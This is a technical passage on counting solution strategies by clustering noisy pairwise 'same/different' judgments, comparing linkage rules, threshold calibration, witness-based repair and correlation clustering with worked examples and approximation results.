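Camps and colleagues point out that thresholding s\* ignores all evidence that two solutions differ, and that single linkage is prone to "stringy" clusters. They propose weighing both kinds of evidence. If x is the same as y and y differs from z, then x differs from z, so a chain with exactly one "different" link is evidence that its two ends differ. The strength of a "different" link can be one minus the pair's score, and a chain is again as strong as its weakest link. Two solutions go together if the best evidence for "same" is stronger than the best evidence for "different".

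In the running example, the strongest evidence that S3 and S4 are the same is their own score of 0.7. But S3 is the same as S2 (0.8), S2 differs from S5 (0.9), and S5 is the same as S4 (0.9). This chain is evidence that S3 and S4 differ, and its strength of 0.8 exceeds 0.7, so they go in separate clusters. For S2 and S3, the evidence is 0.8 for "same" and at most 0.7 for "different", so they stay together. Working through all ten pairs gives the clusters {S1}, {S2, S3}, and {S4, S5} without a threshold.

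The method can also end in a tie. Camps and colleagues describe three people who sort the items A, B and C. One puts A with B, another puts B with C, and the third puts all three together. The pooled scores are 2/3 for A and B, 2/3 for B and C, and 1/3 for A and C, so a majority vote on each pair gives a non-transitive triple. Pooling can therefore create a conflict even when each judge is consistent. For every pair, the evidence for "same" and for "different" is equally strong at 2/3, so the method leaves all three pairs undecided. Single linkage at 0.5 would put A, B and C together, as only one of the three people did.

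### Complete linkage

Complete linkage scores two clusters by the lowest similarity score between a solution in one and a solution in the other. It merges them only if that score reaches the threshold, so no cluster contains a pair that counts as "different". At a fixed threshold, it therefore implements Williamson's other option.

With yes-or-no answers, this option left three groupings of the running example and no basis for choosing among them. Scores provide a basis because complete linkage merges the highest-scoring pairs first. S4 and S5 merge at 0.9, then S2 and S3 merge at 0.8. S1 cannot join S2 and S3 because S1 and S3 score only 0.2. The two pairs cannot merge because S2 and S5 score only 0.1. The result is {S1}, {S2, S3}, and {S4, S5}.

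Complete linkage has the opposite weakness to single linkage: it can split solutions that share a strategy. A true group of eight contains 28 pairs, and with yes-or-no answers the group stays whole only if the judge calls every pair "same". If the judge wrongly answers "different" for 5% of pairs that share a strategy, the probability of this is 0.95^28, or about 24%. Otherwise the group breaks into at least two clusters, and the researcher counts a strategy that isn't there. The probability of staying whole is 74% for a group of four and about 0.2% for a group of sixteen. Larger samples therefore make complete linkage less accurate too, by inflating the strategy count.

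A false "same" can inflate the count too. Suppose the judge wrongly matches x, from one true group, with y, from another, and is right about all other pairs. If x and y merge early, the cluster {x, y} can no longer join either group, because x differs from the rest of y's group and y differs from the rest of x's, so the two strategies end up as three clusters. Graded scores reduce this risk if false matches tend to score lower than true ones, since the true matches then merge first. With yes-or-no answers, all matches tie, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

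### Average linkage

Average linkage uses the mean of all the pair scores between two clusters. When the clusters are large, one stray answer can neither force a merge nor prevent one. In the earlier example with two groups of eight, suppose "same" counts as 1, "different" counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Once each group has formed, joining them would take at least 32 false "same" answers among the 64 cross pairs, while a 2% error rate would produce only one or two.

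This protection builds up only as the clusters grow. Two single solutions have only one pair between them, so average linkage is at first exactly as vulnerable as the other two rules. A mistaken early merge is permanent because none of these procedures undoes merges.

Average linkage can also group two solutions that the judge usually called "different". At a threshold of 0.4, it adds S1 to the cluster {S2, S3} because S1's scores of 0.6 with S2 and 0.2 with S3 average 0.4. The score of 0.2 means that the judge called S1 and S3 "different" in eight of ten calls.

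That merge is also a close call. The next-best merge would join {S2, S3} with {S4, S5}, and the four pairs between them have a mean of (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 0.375. If S3 and S5 had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the mean would be 0.425 and these two clusters would merge first. Ten calls per pair are too few to rule out a difference of that size.

Average linkage is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Single and complete linkage use only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the clusters as long as the threshold moves with it. Average linkage takes a mean, so it matters whether 0.8 represents twice as much similarity as 0.4, and there is little reason to think that the share of "same" answers is proportional to similarity.

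Software packages offer two versions of average linkage. The first takes the mean over all pairs between two clusters. In the second, when two clusters merge, their new score with any other cluster is the mean of the two scores they had with it separately, regardless of their sizes. In the running example, the score between {S1, S2, S3} and {S4, S5} is about 0.27 in the first version and 0.21 in the second, where S1 alone counts as much as S2 and S3 together. Researchers who report a threshold for average linkage should therefore say which version they used. The figures below use the first version.

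### The running example across thresholds

At a threshold of 0.5, single linkage puts all five solutions in one cluster, which contradicts all six "different" judgments. Average and complete linkage both give {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5}, which contradicts two "same" judgments, S1 with S2 and S3 with S4.

The table shows which thresholds produce each strategy count under each linkage rule. Each range excludes its lower end and includes its upper end.

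| Strategy count | Single linkage | Average linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.6 | up to 0.27 | only at 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.27 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 5 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

Above 0.7 the three linkage rules agree, because only S2 with S3 and S4 with S5 can still count as "same" and no non-transitive triples remain. The rules agree at any threshold where the judgments are transitive. Every pair within a true group then reaches the threshold, and every pair between groups falls short of it. The highest, mean and lowest scores between two clusters therefore all lie on the same side of the threshold, so every rule merges the same clusters.

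Where the judgments conflict, single linkage never produces more strategies than average or complete linkage at the same threshold. If the mean or lowest pairwise score between two clusters reaches the threshold, the highest score does too, so each cluster from average or complete linkage fits inside a single-linkage cluster.

Two clusterings can have the same number of strategies but group the solutions differently. Single linkage at 0.7 and average linkage at 0.4 both give two strategies, but single linkage groups the solutions into {S1} and {S2, S3, S4, S5}, while average linkage groups them into {S1, S2, S3} and {S4, S5}. A paper that reports only the number of strategies would hide this difference.

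Average and complete linkage give three strategies over a wide range of thresholds, but here that is weak evidence that three is the right number. Single linkage gives three only at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.8, so the stability depends partly on the linkage rule and not only on the solutions.

### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

A threshold of 0.5 has no special standing. If people have labelled some pairs as "same" or "different", a researcher can look for the threshold that best reproduces their labels:

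1. Draw pairs of solutions from many problems and have people label them.
2. Have the judge score the same pairs, with as many calls per pair as the real study will use.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the pairs that people labelled "different" but the threshold makes "same", and the reverse.
4. Choose the threshold with the fewest errors, or the lowest total cost if one kind of error does more harm.
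5. Measure the error rates again on problems that played no part in the choice.

The mix of labelled pairs strongly affects a threshold's measured accuracy. If 90% of the pairs are "different", a threshold so high that nothing counts as "same" is right 90% of the time. It helps to look at the error rates for "same" and "different" pairs separately, and to include enough pairs near the boundary.

Without labels, researchers sometimes calibrate one measure against another. Byun and colleagues, who had no labels for the generated hypotheses in their biology study, chose a threshold of 0.77 for their embedding measure because it then marked about as many pairs "same" as their other methods did. At the chosen thresholds, the embeddings, a measure of shared words and a language-model judge agreed with one another on 85% to 89% of pairs. No threshold they tried made any two methods agree on every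 pair.

Two methods can answer "same" equally often overall but for different pairs. On the pairs in which Byun and colleagues had replaced the first step, their judge answered "different" for 83% under its standard written criteria. Embeddings with a threshold of 0.77 did so for 8%, and the word-based measure for none. These constructed pairs were an unusually hard test for text similarity because they shared almost all of their text, but two math solutions that differ only in one decisive step would be similarly hard.

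Even with good labels, the threshold that works best for pairs may not be the best one for counting strategies. The pair error rate weights every labelled pair equally, but under a linkage rule a single wrong pair can merge or split whole groups. The sixteen solutions in two true groups from the earlier example form 56 pairs within groups and 64 between them. Suppose, with invented rates, that a lower threshold gives 2% false "same" answers and 5% false "different" answers, and that a higher one gives 0.1% and 20%.

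| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong pairs out of 120 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| Chance that single linkage joins the two groups | 73% | 6% |
| Chance that complete linkage keeps a given group whole | 24% | 0.2% |

The threshold and the linkage rule have to be chosen together. The lower threshold produces little more than a third as many pairwise errors as the higher one. But with single linkage, the higher threshold is better because it gives the correct count of two about 94% of the time, compared with 27% for the lower one. With complete linkage, the lower threshold is the better of the two, and an even lower one might improve on it.

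To tune for counts directly, a researcher needs complete sets of solutions that people have sorted into strategies, not scattered pairs. The researcher can then run the judge and the linkage rule on each set at several thresholds and compare the resulting clusters with the human ones. Comparing only the number of clusters would hide errors, because a false merge and a false split in the same set cancel out. However, complete sets take a lot of labeling. Twenty problems with sixteen solutions each contain 2,400 pairs, and people who label them pair by pair can also produce non-transitive triples.

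### Testing each judgment against the other answers

Another approach is to correct the judgments before clustering. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with their model's comparisons of eight final answers to a problem. Their repair rule uses the other answers as evidence for or against each judgment that two answers are equivalent.

1. The procedure sets aside exact duplicates but remembers how often each answer occurred. The model compares every pair of distinct answers, and a matrix records the results. If all eight answers differ in form, the matrix is eight by eight.
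2. For each pair x and y marked equivalent, every other answer w is a witness. It supports the pair if the matrix marks w as equivalent to both x and y, or to neither.
3. If fewer than 60% of the witnesses support the pair, the procedure changes the entry to "not equivalent". Otherwise the entry stays.
4. Union-find groups the answers that are still linked.
5. Each group gets one vote for every original answer in it, duplicates included. If the largest group has at least five of the eight votes, one of its members becomes the reference answer. If not, there is no majority.

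With n distinct answers, the test in the third step is

agree(x, y) = (number of witnesses w with V(x, w) = V(y, w)) / (n − 2) ≥ 0.6,

where V is the matrix entry for a pair. Eight distinct answers leave six witnesses for each pair, of which four must support it. If there are only two distinct answers, there are no witnesses and the procedure skips the test.

With many witnesses, this deals well with isolated errors of both kinds. Suppose the eight answers form two true groups of four, and the model wrongly marks one pair across the groups as equivalent. Each of the six witnesses is equivalent to only one member of that pair, so none supports the false link and it is removed. Correct links involving either of those two answers keep the support of five of the six witnesses. If the model instead misses one equivalence within a group, the other links pass the test and union-find still puts the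 two answers together. Single linkage would handle only the missed equivalence correctly, and complete linkage could split a group because of that missed equivalence.

For a lone non-transitive triple, the grouping depends on which pair the procedure tests first. Suppose the model marks A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. Each pair has one witness, the third solution. If the procedure starts with A and B, the witness C is equivalent to B but not to A, so the support is 0 and the procedure cuts the link. It then tests B and C using the updated matrix. The witness A is now equivalent to neither, so the support is 1 and the link stays. The groups are {A} and {B, C}. If the procedure had started with B and C, it would have cut that link and kept A with B.

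The order can even determine the reference answer. Suppose that, among eight answers, A occurred three times, B twice and C three times. Starting with A and B gives {B, C} a majority of five votes, while starting with B and C gives {A, B} the majority. Transitive closure would put all eight votes in one group, even though the model had labeled A and C as different answers.

The rule favours splitting, because it can turn "equivalent" into "not equivalent" but never the reverse. This suits its original purpose, since a false merge can create a majority that doesn't exist and put a wrong answer into the training data, while a false split usually loses one problem. Aggarwal and colleagues could tolerate such losses because they had generated 382,920 problems and still had 248,748 after all their filters. In a strategy count, however, a false split counts one strategy as two.

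At a threshold of 0.5, the repair rule gives the running example a count between those of single and complete linkage. Each pair has three witnesses, so two of them must support it. S1 and S2 keep their link because S4 and S5 match neither of them. S2 and S3 lose theirs because S1 matches only S2 and S4 matches only S3. Once that link is gone, S2 supports the link between S3 and S4, so they stay together. S4 and S5 also keep their link, which gives {S1, S2} and {S3, S4, S5}. Starting from the other end of the chain gives {S1, S2, S3} and {S4, S5}. The scores do not affect which grouping results, because the rule uses only the yes-or-no answers and treats the 0.6 between S1 and S2 the same as the 0.9 between S4 and S5.

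## Correlation clustering

In the running example, the repair rule's two groupings each contradict two of the judge's ten answers. That is the fewest any partition of the five solutions can contradict, though the repair rule does not search for this minimum.

Correlation clustering chooses the partition that contradicts the fewest judgments, which is one way to make Williamson's "nearest" equivalence relation precise. It can overrule both "same" and "different" answers, whereas transitive closure overrules only "different" answers and complete linkage at a fixed threshold overrules only "same" answers.

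### The objective

Let E⁺ be the set of pairs that the judge calls "same" and E⁻ the set of pairs that it calls "different". The cost of a partition P is

cost(P) = (number of pairs in E⁺ that P separates) + (number of pairs in E⁻ that P puts together).

The problem is to find a partition with the lowest cost. *Correlation Clustering* (Bansal, Blum and Chawla, 2004) gave it its modern form, although *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (García-Soriano and Schohn, 2026) traces early versions to the 1960s. The researcher doesn't set the number of clusters in advance. If every answer is "same", the best partition has one cluster, and if every answer is "different", each solution gets its own cluster.

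Every partition contradicts at least one answer in each non-transitive triple, so if no two triples in a set of non-transitive triples share a pair, the cost is at least the number of triples in the set. In the running example at a threshold of 0.5, (S1, S2, S3) and (S3, S4, S5) share only S3, so the cost is at least 2. The third non-transitive triple, (S2, S3, S4), doesn't raise the bound because it shares a pair with each of the others. For example, separating S2 from S3 resolves both (S1, S2, S3) and (S2, S3, S4) by contradicting a single answer.

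### Five tied partitions

Five of the 52 partitions reach the minimum of 2. The last column gives a weighted cost, explained below.

| Partition | Strategies | "Same" pairs separated | "Different" pairs together | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 | S1–S2, S3–S4 | none | 0.3 |
| {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5} | 2 | S2–S3 | S3–S5 | 0.4 |
| {S1, S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 2 | S3–S4 | S1–S3 | 0.5 |
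| {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 | S2–S3, S3–S4 | none | 0.5 |
| {S1, S2}, {S3, S4}, {S5} | 3 | S2–S3, S4–S5 | none | 0.7 |

Two of these partitions have two strategies and three have three, so the objective alone doesn't determine the number of strategies. Software normally returns only one optimal partition, and which one may depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the input. A researcher who reports the count from a single run may not notice the tie.

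Changing one answer would also break the tie. If the judge had called S3 and S5 "same", the partition {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5} would contradict only one answer and every other partition would contradict at least two, so the strategy count would be 2. The judge called S3 and S5 "same" in four of ten calls.

### Using the scores as weights

Correlation clustering can also use the scores themselves if each pair has a weight w, positive for evidence that two solutions share a strategy and negative for evidence that they don't. The cost of a partition is then the total size of the weights it contradicts. Equivalently, the best partition has the highest total weight inside its clusters, because

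cost(P) = (sum of all positive weights) − (sum of the weights of pairs that P puts together).

A simple choice is w = score − 0.5, which gives the pair S1 and S2 a weight of 0.1 and the pair S4 and S5 a weight of 0.4. The positive weights add up to 1.0. The partition {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} keeps 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of that inside its clusters, so its penalty is 0.3, lower than that of any other partition. This breaks the tie, but the next-best partition's penalty is only 0.1 higher. One more "same" call for S3 and S5 would tie the two partitions at 0.3, and two more would change the answer from three strategies to two.

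The cut-off of 0.5 also matters. With w = score − t, the total inside a partition's clusters is the sum of the scores there minus t times the number of pairs there:

- {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} has two pairs inside, with scores that add up to 1.7, so its total is 1.7 − 2t.
- {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5} has four pairs inside, with scores that add up to 2.6, so its total is 2.6 − 4t.

The totals are equal at t = 0.45. Below that cut-off the second partition is better, and at t = 0.4 it wins by 1.0 to 0.9. S3 has then left S2 and joined S4 and S5. The same calculation for all 52 partitions gives the following results, with ties at the boundaries:

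| Cut-off t | Best partition | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | all five apart | 5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | {S1}, {S2}, {S3}, {S4, S5} | 4 |
| 0.45 to 0.8 | {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5} | 2 |
| 0.225 to 0.3 | {S1}, {S2, S3, S4, S5} | 2 |
| below 0.225 | all five together | 1 |

Lowering the threshold of a linkage rule can only merge clusters, so its partitions are nested, but the partitions from correlation clustering may not be. For example, S1 and S2 are in separate clusters at a cut-off of 0.5, together at 0.4, separate again at 0.25 and together at 0.2. A researcher therefore can't treat the clusters at a high cut-off as subdivisions of the strategies at a lower one.

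However, nesting can lead to a lower total. Average linkage at 0.4 gives {S1, S2, S3}, {S4, S5} because it merged S2 with S3 early on and cannot undo a merge. With the weights at this cut-off, that partition totals 0.9, while correlation clustering finds one that totals 1.0.

### Weights from error rates

Under certain assumptions, the partition with the best total weight is also the one that makes the judge's answers most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Assume that a true partition exists, and that the judge errs independently on each pair with two fixed error rates:

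- a is the probability of answering "same" when the strategies differ.
- b is the probability of answering "different" when the strategy is the same.

The probability of all the answers, given a partition, is a product with one factor for each pair. Divide this product by its value for the partition in which every solution is alone. That value doesn't depend on the partition under test, so dividing by it doesn't change which partition comes out best. The factors for separated pairs cancel. For each pair in the same cluster, a ratio remains: the probability of the answer if the strategy is the same, divided by its probability if the strategies differ. Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, so the weights are

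- w = ln((1 − b)/a) for a "same" answer,
- w = −ln((1 − a)/b) for a "different" answer.

These are log-odds weights. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, all weights have the same size, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is a partition that contradicts the fewest judgments. If the rates differ, a judgment is stronger evidence when the error that would make it wrong is the rarer kind. The table includes the two invented pairs of rates from the discussion of thresholds.

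| False "same" rate a | False "different" rate b | Size of a "same" weight | Size of a "different" weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2% | 5% | 3.86 | 2.98 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 6.68 | 1.61 |

In the last row, a single "same" answer outweighs four "different" answers.

The derivation extends to repeated calls. Write A for the size of a "same" weight and B for the size of a "different" weight. If k out of n independent calls return "same", the pair's weight is kA − (n − k)B. With the score s = k/n, this equals

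n(A + B) · (s − B/(A + B)).

The factor in front is the same for every pair, so it does not affect which partition is best. The maximum-likelihood weight is therefore the score minus a cut-off, B/(A + B), which depends only on the error rates. Equal rates give a cut-off of 0.5. Rates of 2% and 5% per call give about 0.44, and the running example then has two strategies. Swapping the rates gives about 0.56 and three strategies. The researcher needs labelled pairs to estimate these rates, because the scores alone are not enough.

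However, the running example's scores don't fit such low error rates. If two solutions share a strategy and each call independently has a 5% chance of error, four or more of ten calls will return "different" about one time in a thousand. S1 and S2 got four "different" answers and six "same" answers, a result that would be even less likely if their strategies differed. Scores in the middle of the range suggest that some pairs are harder to judge than others, or that similarity is a matter of degree.

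A researcher with labelled pairs can drop the assumption that all pairs share the same error rates. For each score, let p be the share of labelled pairs with that score that people call "same", and let π be the share of "same" among all labelled pairs. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

w = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

The second term removes the effect of the share of labelled pairs that are "same". If that share is 80%, even a pair with p = 0.6 has a negative weight, because its score is more typical of "different" pairs than of "same" pairs. Values of p near 0 or 1 need smoothing. Otherwise a score such as the 0 for S1 and S5 could get an infinite negative weight from only ten calls, and no other evidence could then put the two solutions in the same cluster.

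### The prior over partitions

Choosing the most probable partition without further information assumes that all partitions are equally likely before the judge answers. This assumption makes some numbers of strategies much more likely than others. Sixteen solutions have about 10.5 billion partitions. About 88% of these have between five and eight clusters, and about three in a million have one or two. Any given pair of solutions shares a cluster in only 13% of them. In Wu and colleagues' data, by contrast, one strategy often covered most of the solutions.

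With 120 consistent answers, the evidence will usually outweigh the prior, but the prior matters more when the answers conflict. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5 and an error rate of 15% for both kinds of error, each additional contradiction multiplies a partition's probability by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Adding up the probabilities of the 52 partitions separately for each number of strategies gives the probability of each count. If all partitions are equally likely beforehand, three strategies have a probability of 56%, two have 32% and four have 11%. If all counts from one to five are equally likely beforehand, three strategies have 38% and two have 36%. A distribution over counts is more informative than a single count from one of the five tied partitions.

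Researchers can also favor fewer strategies by adding a fixed penalty per cluster to the objective. With weights of score − 0.5, a penalty slightly above 0.1 per cluster changes the answer from three strategies to two. Few studies would have a firm basis for choosing the size of the penalty.

### When errors are not independent

Stable bridge solutions violate the independence assumption. Suppose five solutions complete the square, four use the derivative, and a tenth does both. The judge matches the tenth solution with all nine others and correctly separates those nine into two groups.

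| Placement of the combined solution | Contradictions |
|---|---|
| With the five | 4 |
| With the four | 5 |
| Alone | 9 |
| All ten solutions together | 20 |

Correlation clustering puts the combined solution with the group of five, so the count stays at 2, whereas single linkage would merge everything into one cluster. But the only reason to prefer the group of five is that it is larger. Under the independent-error model with an error rate of 5%, this placement is 19 times as probable as placing the solution with the smaller group, because it requires one fewer mistake. If each pair is judged ten times and all ten calls agree, the ratio rises to 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. The model counts each "same" answer as independent evidence, although all of them come from a single fact about the combined solution.

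Several bridge solutions can still merge two strategies. With six combined solutions that all match each other, keeping the original groups of five and four apart contradicts at least 6 × 4 = 24 judgments, while putting everything together contradicts 5 × 4 = 20. The strategy count drops to 1, even though the judge called all twenty pairs between the original groups "different".

A judge that consistently misreads one solution causes a similar problem, since its wrong answers all involve that solution. Counting the contradictions that involve each solution can help identify these cases. Independent errors would be spread across the solutions, but in the example with one combined solution, all four contradictions involve it. A researcher can then examine that solution and perhaps report the count with and without it.

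### Finding the best partition

Bansal and colleagues proved that correlation clustering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of solutions, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But strategy counts usually involve only a few dozen solutions, and the exact answer can still be computed for that many.

Five solutions require checking only 52 partitions. For sixteen, a program can find the best partition of every subset, starting with the smallest. For each subset, it tries every possible cluster containing the subset's first solution and looks up the best partition of the rest. The program checks fewer than 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) combinations. The number triples with each additional solution, so larger samples need another method.

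An integer program is the usual choice. It has a variable x for each pair, which is 1 if the partition separates the two solutions and 0 if it puts them together. Cao and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering via Repulsion*, give the standard formulation:

minimise Σ x(u, v) over "same" pairs + Σ (1 − x(u, v)) over "different" pairs,

subject to x(u, v) ≤ x(u, w) + x(w, v) for all u, v and w.

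The constraint enforces transitivity. If u and w share a cluster, and w and v do too, both terms on the right are 0, so x(u, v) must also be 0. Sixteen solutions need 120 variables and 1,680 constraints, and thirty-two need 496 variables and 14,880 constraints. Standard solvers can usually handle programs of this size, though they take longer when many of the judgments conflict.

The solver can also show whether tied partitions have different numbers of clusters. After finding the lowest objective value, the researcher adds it as a constraint and solves the program twice more, once for the fewest clusters and once for the most. To count clusters, the program needs one more variable per math solution, which is 1 if no earlier solution is in the same cluster. For the running example at a threshold of 0.5, the range is 2 to 3 clusters.

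### The random-pivot algorithm

For thousands of items, exact methods become too slow, and researchers use approximation algorithms. Ailon, Charikar and Newman (2008), in *Aggregating Inconsistent Information*, introduced a very simple one:

1. Pick a random solution, the pivot, from those that have no cluster yet.
2. Put the pivot in a new cluster with every remaining solution that it matches.
3. Repeat until every solution has a cluster.

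Greedy clustering follows the same steps but takes its pivots in list order. The algorithm also needs few judge calls because it compares each pivot only with the remaining solutions.

On average, the algorithm produces at most three times as many contradictions as the best partition. The lecture notes *Correlation Clustering* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) give a short proof, outlined below.

1. The algorithm contradicts the answer for a pair only if the pivot forms a non-transitive triple with that pair. If the pivot matches both solutions, they go into the same cluster, which is wrong only if the judge called them "different". If it matches exactly one, they are separated, which is wrong only if the judge called them "same". If it matches neither, both wait for a later round. Pairs that include the pivot itself always follow the judge's answer.
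2. For each non-transitive triple T, let p(T) be the probability that all three members are still waiting when one of them becomes the pivot. When this happens, T causes exactly one contradiction, on the pair opposite the pivot. The expected number of contradictions is therefore the sum of p(T) over all non-transitive triples.
3. The three members of T are equally likely to be the pivot, so T causes a contradiction on any given one of its pairs with probability p(T)/3. A pair can suffer only one contradiction in a run. For each pair, the values p(T)/3 of all the triples that contain it therefore add up to at most 1.
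4. The best partition contradicts at least one pair in each non-transitive triple. Charge p(T)/3 to such a pair for every T. No pair receives more than 1 in total, so the best partition has at least as many contradictions as the sum of all p(T)/3. This is one third of the algorithm's expected number.

Behnezhad, Charikar and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlation Clustering Beyond the Pivot Algorithm* that the factor of 3 is tight, so no better analysis of the same algorithm could lower it. A single wrong judgment can bring the algorithm close to this factor. Suppose sixteen solutions all share a strategy, but the judge wrongly calls one pair "different". Keeping all sixteen together contradicts only that judgment. With probability 2/16, the first pivot belongs to the misjudged pair and the algorithm leaves out the other member, which contradicts 14 judgments and adds a false strategy. The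 expected number of contradictions is (2/16) × 14 + (14/16) × 1 = 2.625, and it approaches 3 for larger groups.

In the running example at a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm does much better than its guarantee. It reaches the minimum of 2 contradictions unless S3 is the first pivot, which gives {S1}, {S2, S3, S4}, {S5} with 3 contradictions. The expected number of contradictions is 2.2. But the strategy count is 2 with probability 8/15 and 3 with probability 7/15, so two runs on the same judgments will give different counts about half the time.

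For graded scores, Cordner (2021), in the slides *Improving CC Clusters*, describes a penalty of s for separating a pair with score s and 1 − s for putting it together. The pivot algorithm then runs on the majority answers, and its guarantee weakens to a factor of 5. In the running example, the best partition has a total penalty of 2.7, so the guarantee allows an expected penalty of up to 13.5. Every partition of the five solutions has a penalty of at most 7.9, so the guarantee excludes none of them.

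### Better approximation factors

According to *Constrained Correlation Clustering* (Azizeddin, Kipouridis and Varma, 2026), the first constant-factor algorithm, from Bansal and colleagues, had a factor above 15,000. Later work reduced the factor to 4, then to 3 with the pivot algorithm, and to 2.06 by 2015. Most of these improvements start from the integer program above but allow fractions. The resulting linear program is easy to solve, and the algorithm then rounds the fractions to get an actual partition.

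This approach cannot prove an approximation factor below 2 because it compares an algorithm's result with the linear program's value, which can be close to half the true minimum. Suppose a bridge solution B matches k other solutions that all differ from one another. A partition can put B with only one of them without causing further contradictions, so the minimum is k − 1 contradicted judgments. The linear program allows B to be half separated from each of the k solutions, which gives a value of only k/2. When k is 10, the program's value is 5 and the true minimum is 9. As k grows, the true minimum approaches twice the program's value.

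*Understanding the Cluster LP for Correlation Clustering* (Cao, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger program, the cluster LP. It has a variable for every possible cluster, and the weights of the clusters containing any given solution must add up to 1. B can no longer be half with each of ten solutions, because that would take ten clusters with a weight of one half each. The program's value for this example is exactly k − 1. The number of variables is exponential, but Cao and colleagues showed how to find a nearly optimal solution in polynomial time. They first announced an approximation factor of 1.437, which later papers give as 1.485 after a clarification.

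García-Soriano and Schohn improved the rounding and reached the best factor so far, 1.3865 plus an arbitrarily small amount. Better rounding of this program can't lower the factor much further, because Cao and colleagues found cases in which the true minimum is about 4/3 of the program's value. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 24/23, or about 1.04, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

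The factor of 1.3865 also holds for graded scores with Cordner's costs, where the two charges for a pair add up to 1. For arbitrary weights, which include log-odds weights, the best known factor grows with the logarithm of the number of solutions. These factors are guarantees for the worst possible input, but *Approximation Schemes for Inferring Rankings and Clusterings from Pairwise Data* (Schudy, 2012) gives algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the minimum if the input follows a natural noise model or if there are only a few clusters.

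### Few contradictions and a wrong count

An approximation factor limits the number of contradictions but does little to limit the error in the strategy count. In the running example at a threshold of 0.5, a factor of 3 allows up to six contradictions. Grouping all five solutions together causes six and separating them all causes four, so every count from 1 to 5 satisfies the guarantee. A factor of 1.3865 allows only two contradictions, but the count could still be 2 or 3 because of the tied partitions.

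Rare strategies are the easiest to merge by mistake, because merging small clusters contradicts few judgments. Suppose twelve of sixteen solutions share a strategy and the other four each use a different one. The judge makes four scattered mistakes within the group of twelve, so the best partition has five clusters and contradicts four judgments. Merging two of the single solutions adds only one contradiction, and merging all four adds six. The total is then 10, which is within a factor of 3 of the minimum, but the number of clusters falls from five to two. Splitting the group of twelve in half would add about 30 contradictions and change the number of clusters by only one.

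Solving the problem exactly removes the approximation error, but one wrong judgment can still merge two strategies that have only one solution each. If the judge mistakenly labels those two solutions "same", the best partition puts them together, because no other judgment counts against merging them. When counting strategies, it therefore makes sense to use extra judge calls or human checks on the smallest clusters.

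### Must-link and cannot-link constraints

Human checks can serve as constraints. A must-link forces two solutions into the same cluster, and a cannot-link forces them apart. Either constraint fixes the pair's variable at 0 or 1 in the integer program. In the running example with weights of score − 0.5, a must-link between S3 and S4 changes the best partition to {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5}, while a cannot-link between them leaves the three strategies unchanged. The number of strategies depends on this pair, so it is a good one for a person to check.

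For large inputs, cannot-links make the problem harder to approximate. Cao and Xu achieve a factor just above 2 with both kinds of constraint, and show that a lower factor cannot be achieved if the Unique Games Conjecture from complexity theory is true. With must-links alone, the factor of 1.3865 is still achievable.

Constraints from a language model are riskier because some of them will be wrong. Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, point out that one wrong must-link can permanently join texts that belong apart, and that one wrong cannot-link can force a needless split. Their method treats the constraints as preferences instead. It asks a language model to compare selected texts with their nearest neighbours, and joins texts connected by chains of matches into must-link groups. A clustering that splits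 such a group pays a penalty of

(m − largest part)/(m − 1),

where m is the size of the group and the largest part is the greatest number of its members in one cluster. The penalty never exceeds 1 before weighting, so a large group built on one wrong match cannot dominate the result. The chain S1 to S5 would form one group. Dividing it into {S1, S2} and {S3, S4, S5} would cost (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5.

Across nine text datasets, the method had the best average accuracy and ran about 30 times as fast as the fastest competing constrained method. However, it builds on k-means, which requires the number of clusters as an input, so it cannot determine the number of strategies by itself. Correlation clustering can, and with finite weights it already treats every judgment as a preference that other judgments can outweigh.

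## How the order of comparison changes the clusters

Average linkage, complete linkage and correlation clustering generally need a judgment for every pair, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of solutions. Greedy clustering usually needs far fewer judgments, which is the main reason it is popular. But when judgments conflict, its clusters can depend on the order in which it processes the solutions.

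### The procedure and its cost

1. The first solution starts a cluster and becomes that cluster's first member.
2. The judge compares the next solution with the first member of each existing cluster, starting with the oldest cluster.
3. As soon as the judge answers "same", the solution joins that cluster and the comparisons stop.
4. If every answer is "different", the solution starts a new cluster as its first member.
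5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every solution has a cluster.

Suppose sixteen solutions use two strategies, eight solutions each, and the judge makes no mistakes. The judge compares the first cluster's first member with all 15 other solutions, and the second cluster's first member with the 7 others in its group. That makes 22 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. In general, n solutions that end up in k clusters need at most k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 calls. For 32 solutions in four clusters, the maximum is 118 calls, compared with 496 for every pair. If every solution starts its own cluster, the judge has to compare every pair.

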